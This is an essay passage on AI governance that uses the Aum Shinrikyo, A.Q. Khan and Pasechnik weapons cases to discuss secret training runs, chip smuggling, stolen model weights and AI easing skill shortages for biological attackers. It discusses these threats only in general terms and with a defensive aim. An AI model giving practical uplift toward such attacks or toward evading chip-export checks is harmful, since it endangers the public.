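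The historical record also leaves out people who gave up, which makes institutions look less effective than they are. Aum's first biological attacks, in 1990, went unnoticed at the time. If the cult had disbanded after its leaders were arrested that autumn, historians would probably know it as a strange religious group with a fraud conviction and have no reason to count it as a weapons programme that the police had stopped.

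The long-term record suggests that successful attacks are rare. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted mass-casualty terrorism with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, according to the University of Maryland's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened. If such attacks occurred about once a decade, the chance of a 25-year gap would be 8%. The forecasters were probably too pessimistic, but the gap doesn't show how much governments, the difficulty of the weapons, and terrorists' preference for guns and bombs each contributed to it.

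### From centrifuges to model weights

The weapons cases are most relevant to AI projects that need a lot of hardware, such as a government's secret attempt to train a frontier model. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's mistake, so they would need other evidence to find undeclared ones.

Aum could also have bought chips on a large scale. The Senate investigators cite Japanese press reports that the cult's computer company paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years, which is about the value of the alleged shipments in the recent Californian smuggling case. A seller who checked the buyer's identity would have found a real computer retailer with shops, so verifying the chips' location would have been more useful than checking identity.

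Insiders may have less time to expose an AI project than a weapons program. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after he took the job, but a large training run can finish in months. An engineer might not understand the project's purpose, or work up the courage to report it, until the model was complete.

The comparison is much weaker for model weights. Khan's equipment took months to make and ship, which gave the authorities a chance to stop it at sea, and Libya still couldn't use most of what arrived. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it the same day. Stolen weights are more like Khan's warhead plans than his centrifuges, because recovering one copy leaves any others in circulation. But using the plans still required a factory and scarce nuclear material, while running the weights requires only suitable computers. Watching a suspected thief for years to learn about his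 contacts would therefore be even riskier than it was with Khan.

AI could also reduce the shortage of skill that held Aum back. A capable model might have answered the questions that its virologist couldn't, and pointed out mistakes that his colleagues were afraid to mention. This is the worry behind the expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics. It is unclear how far written advice can replace laboratory practice, and Aum's failures had so many causes that fixing one might not have been enough.

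A group that used AI to plan a biological attack would still have to obtain materials and work with them somewhere. It could face the same kinds of suppliers, neighbours and police as Aum did, and Aum's fear that an order could be traced suggests that they can hinder even people who want to end the world. A group that used AI to attack computer networks would not need to order such materials.
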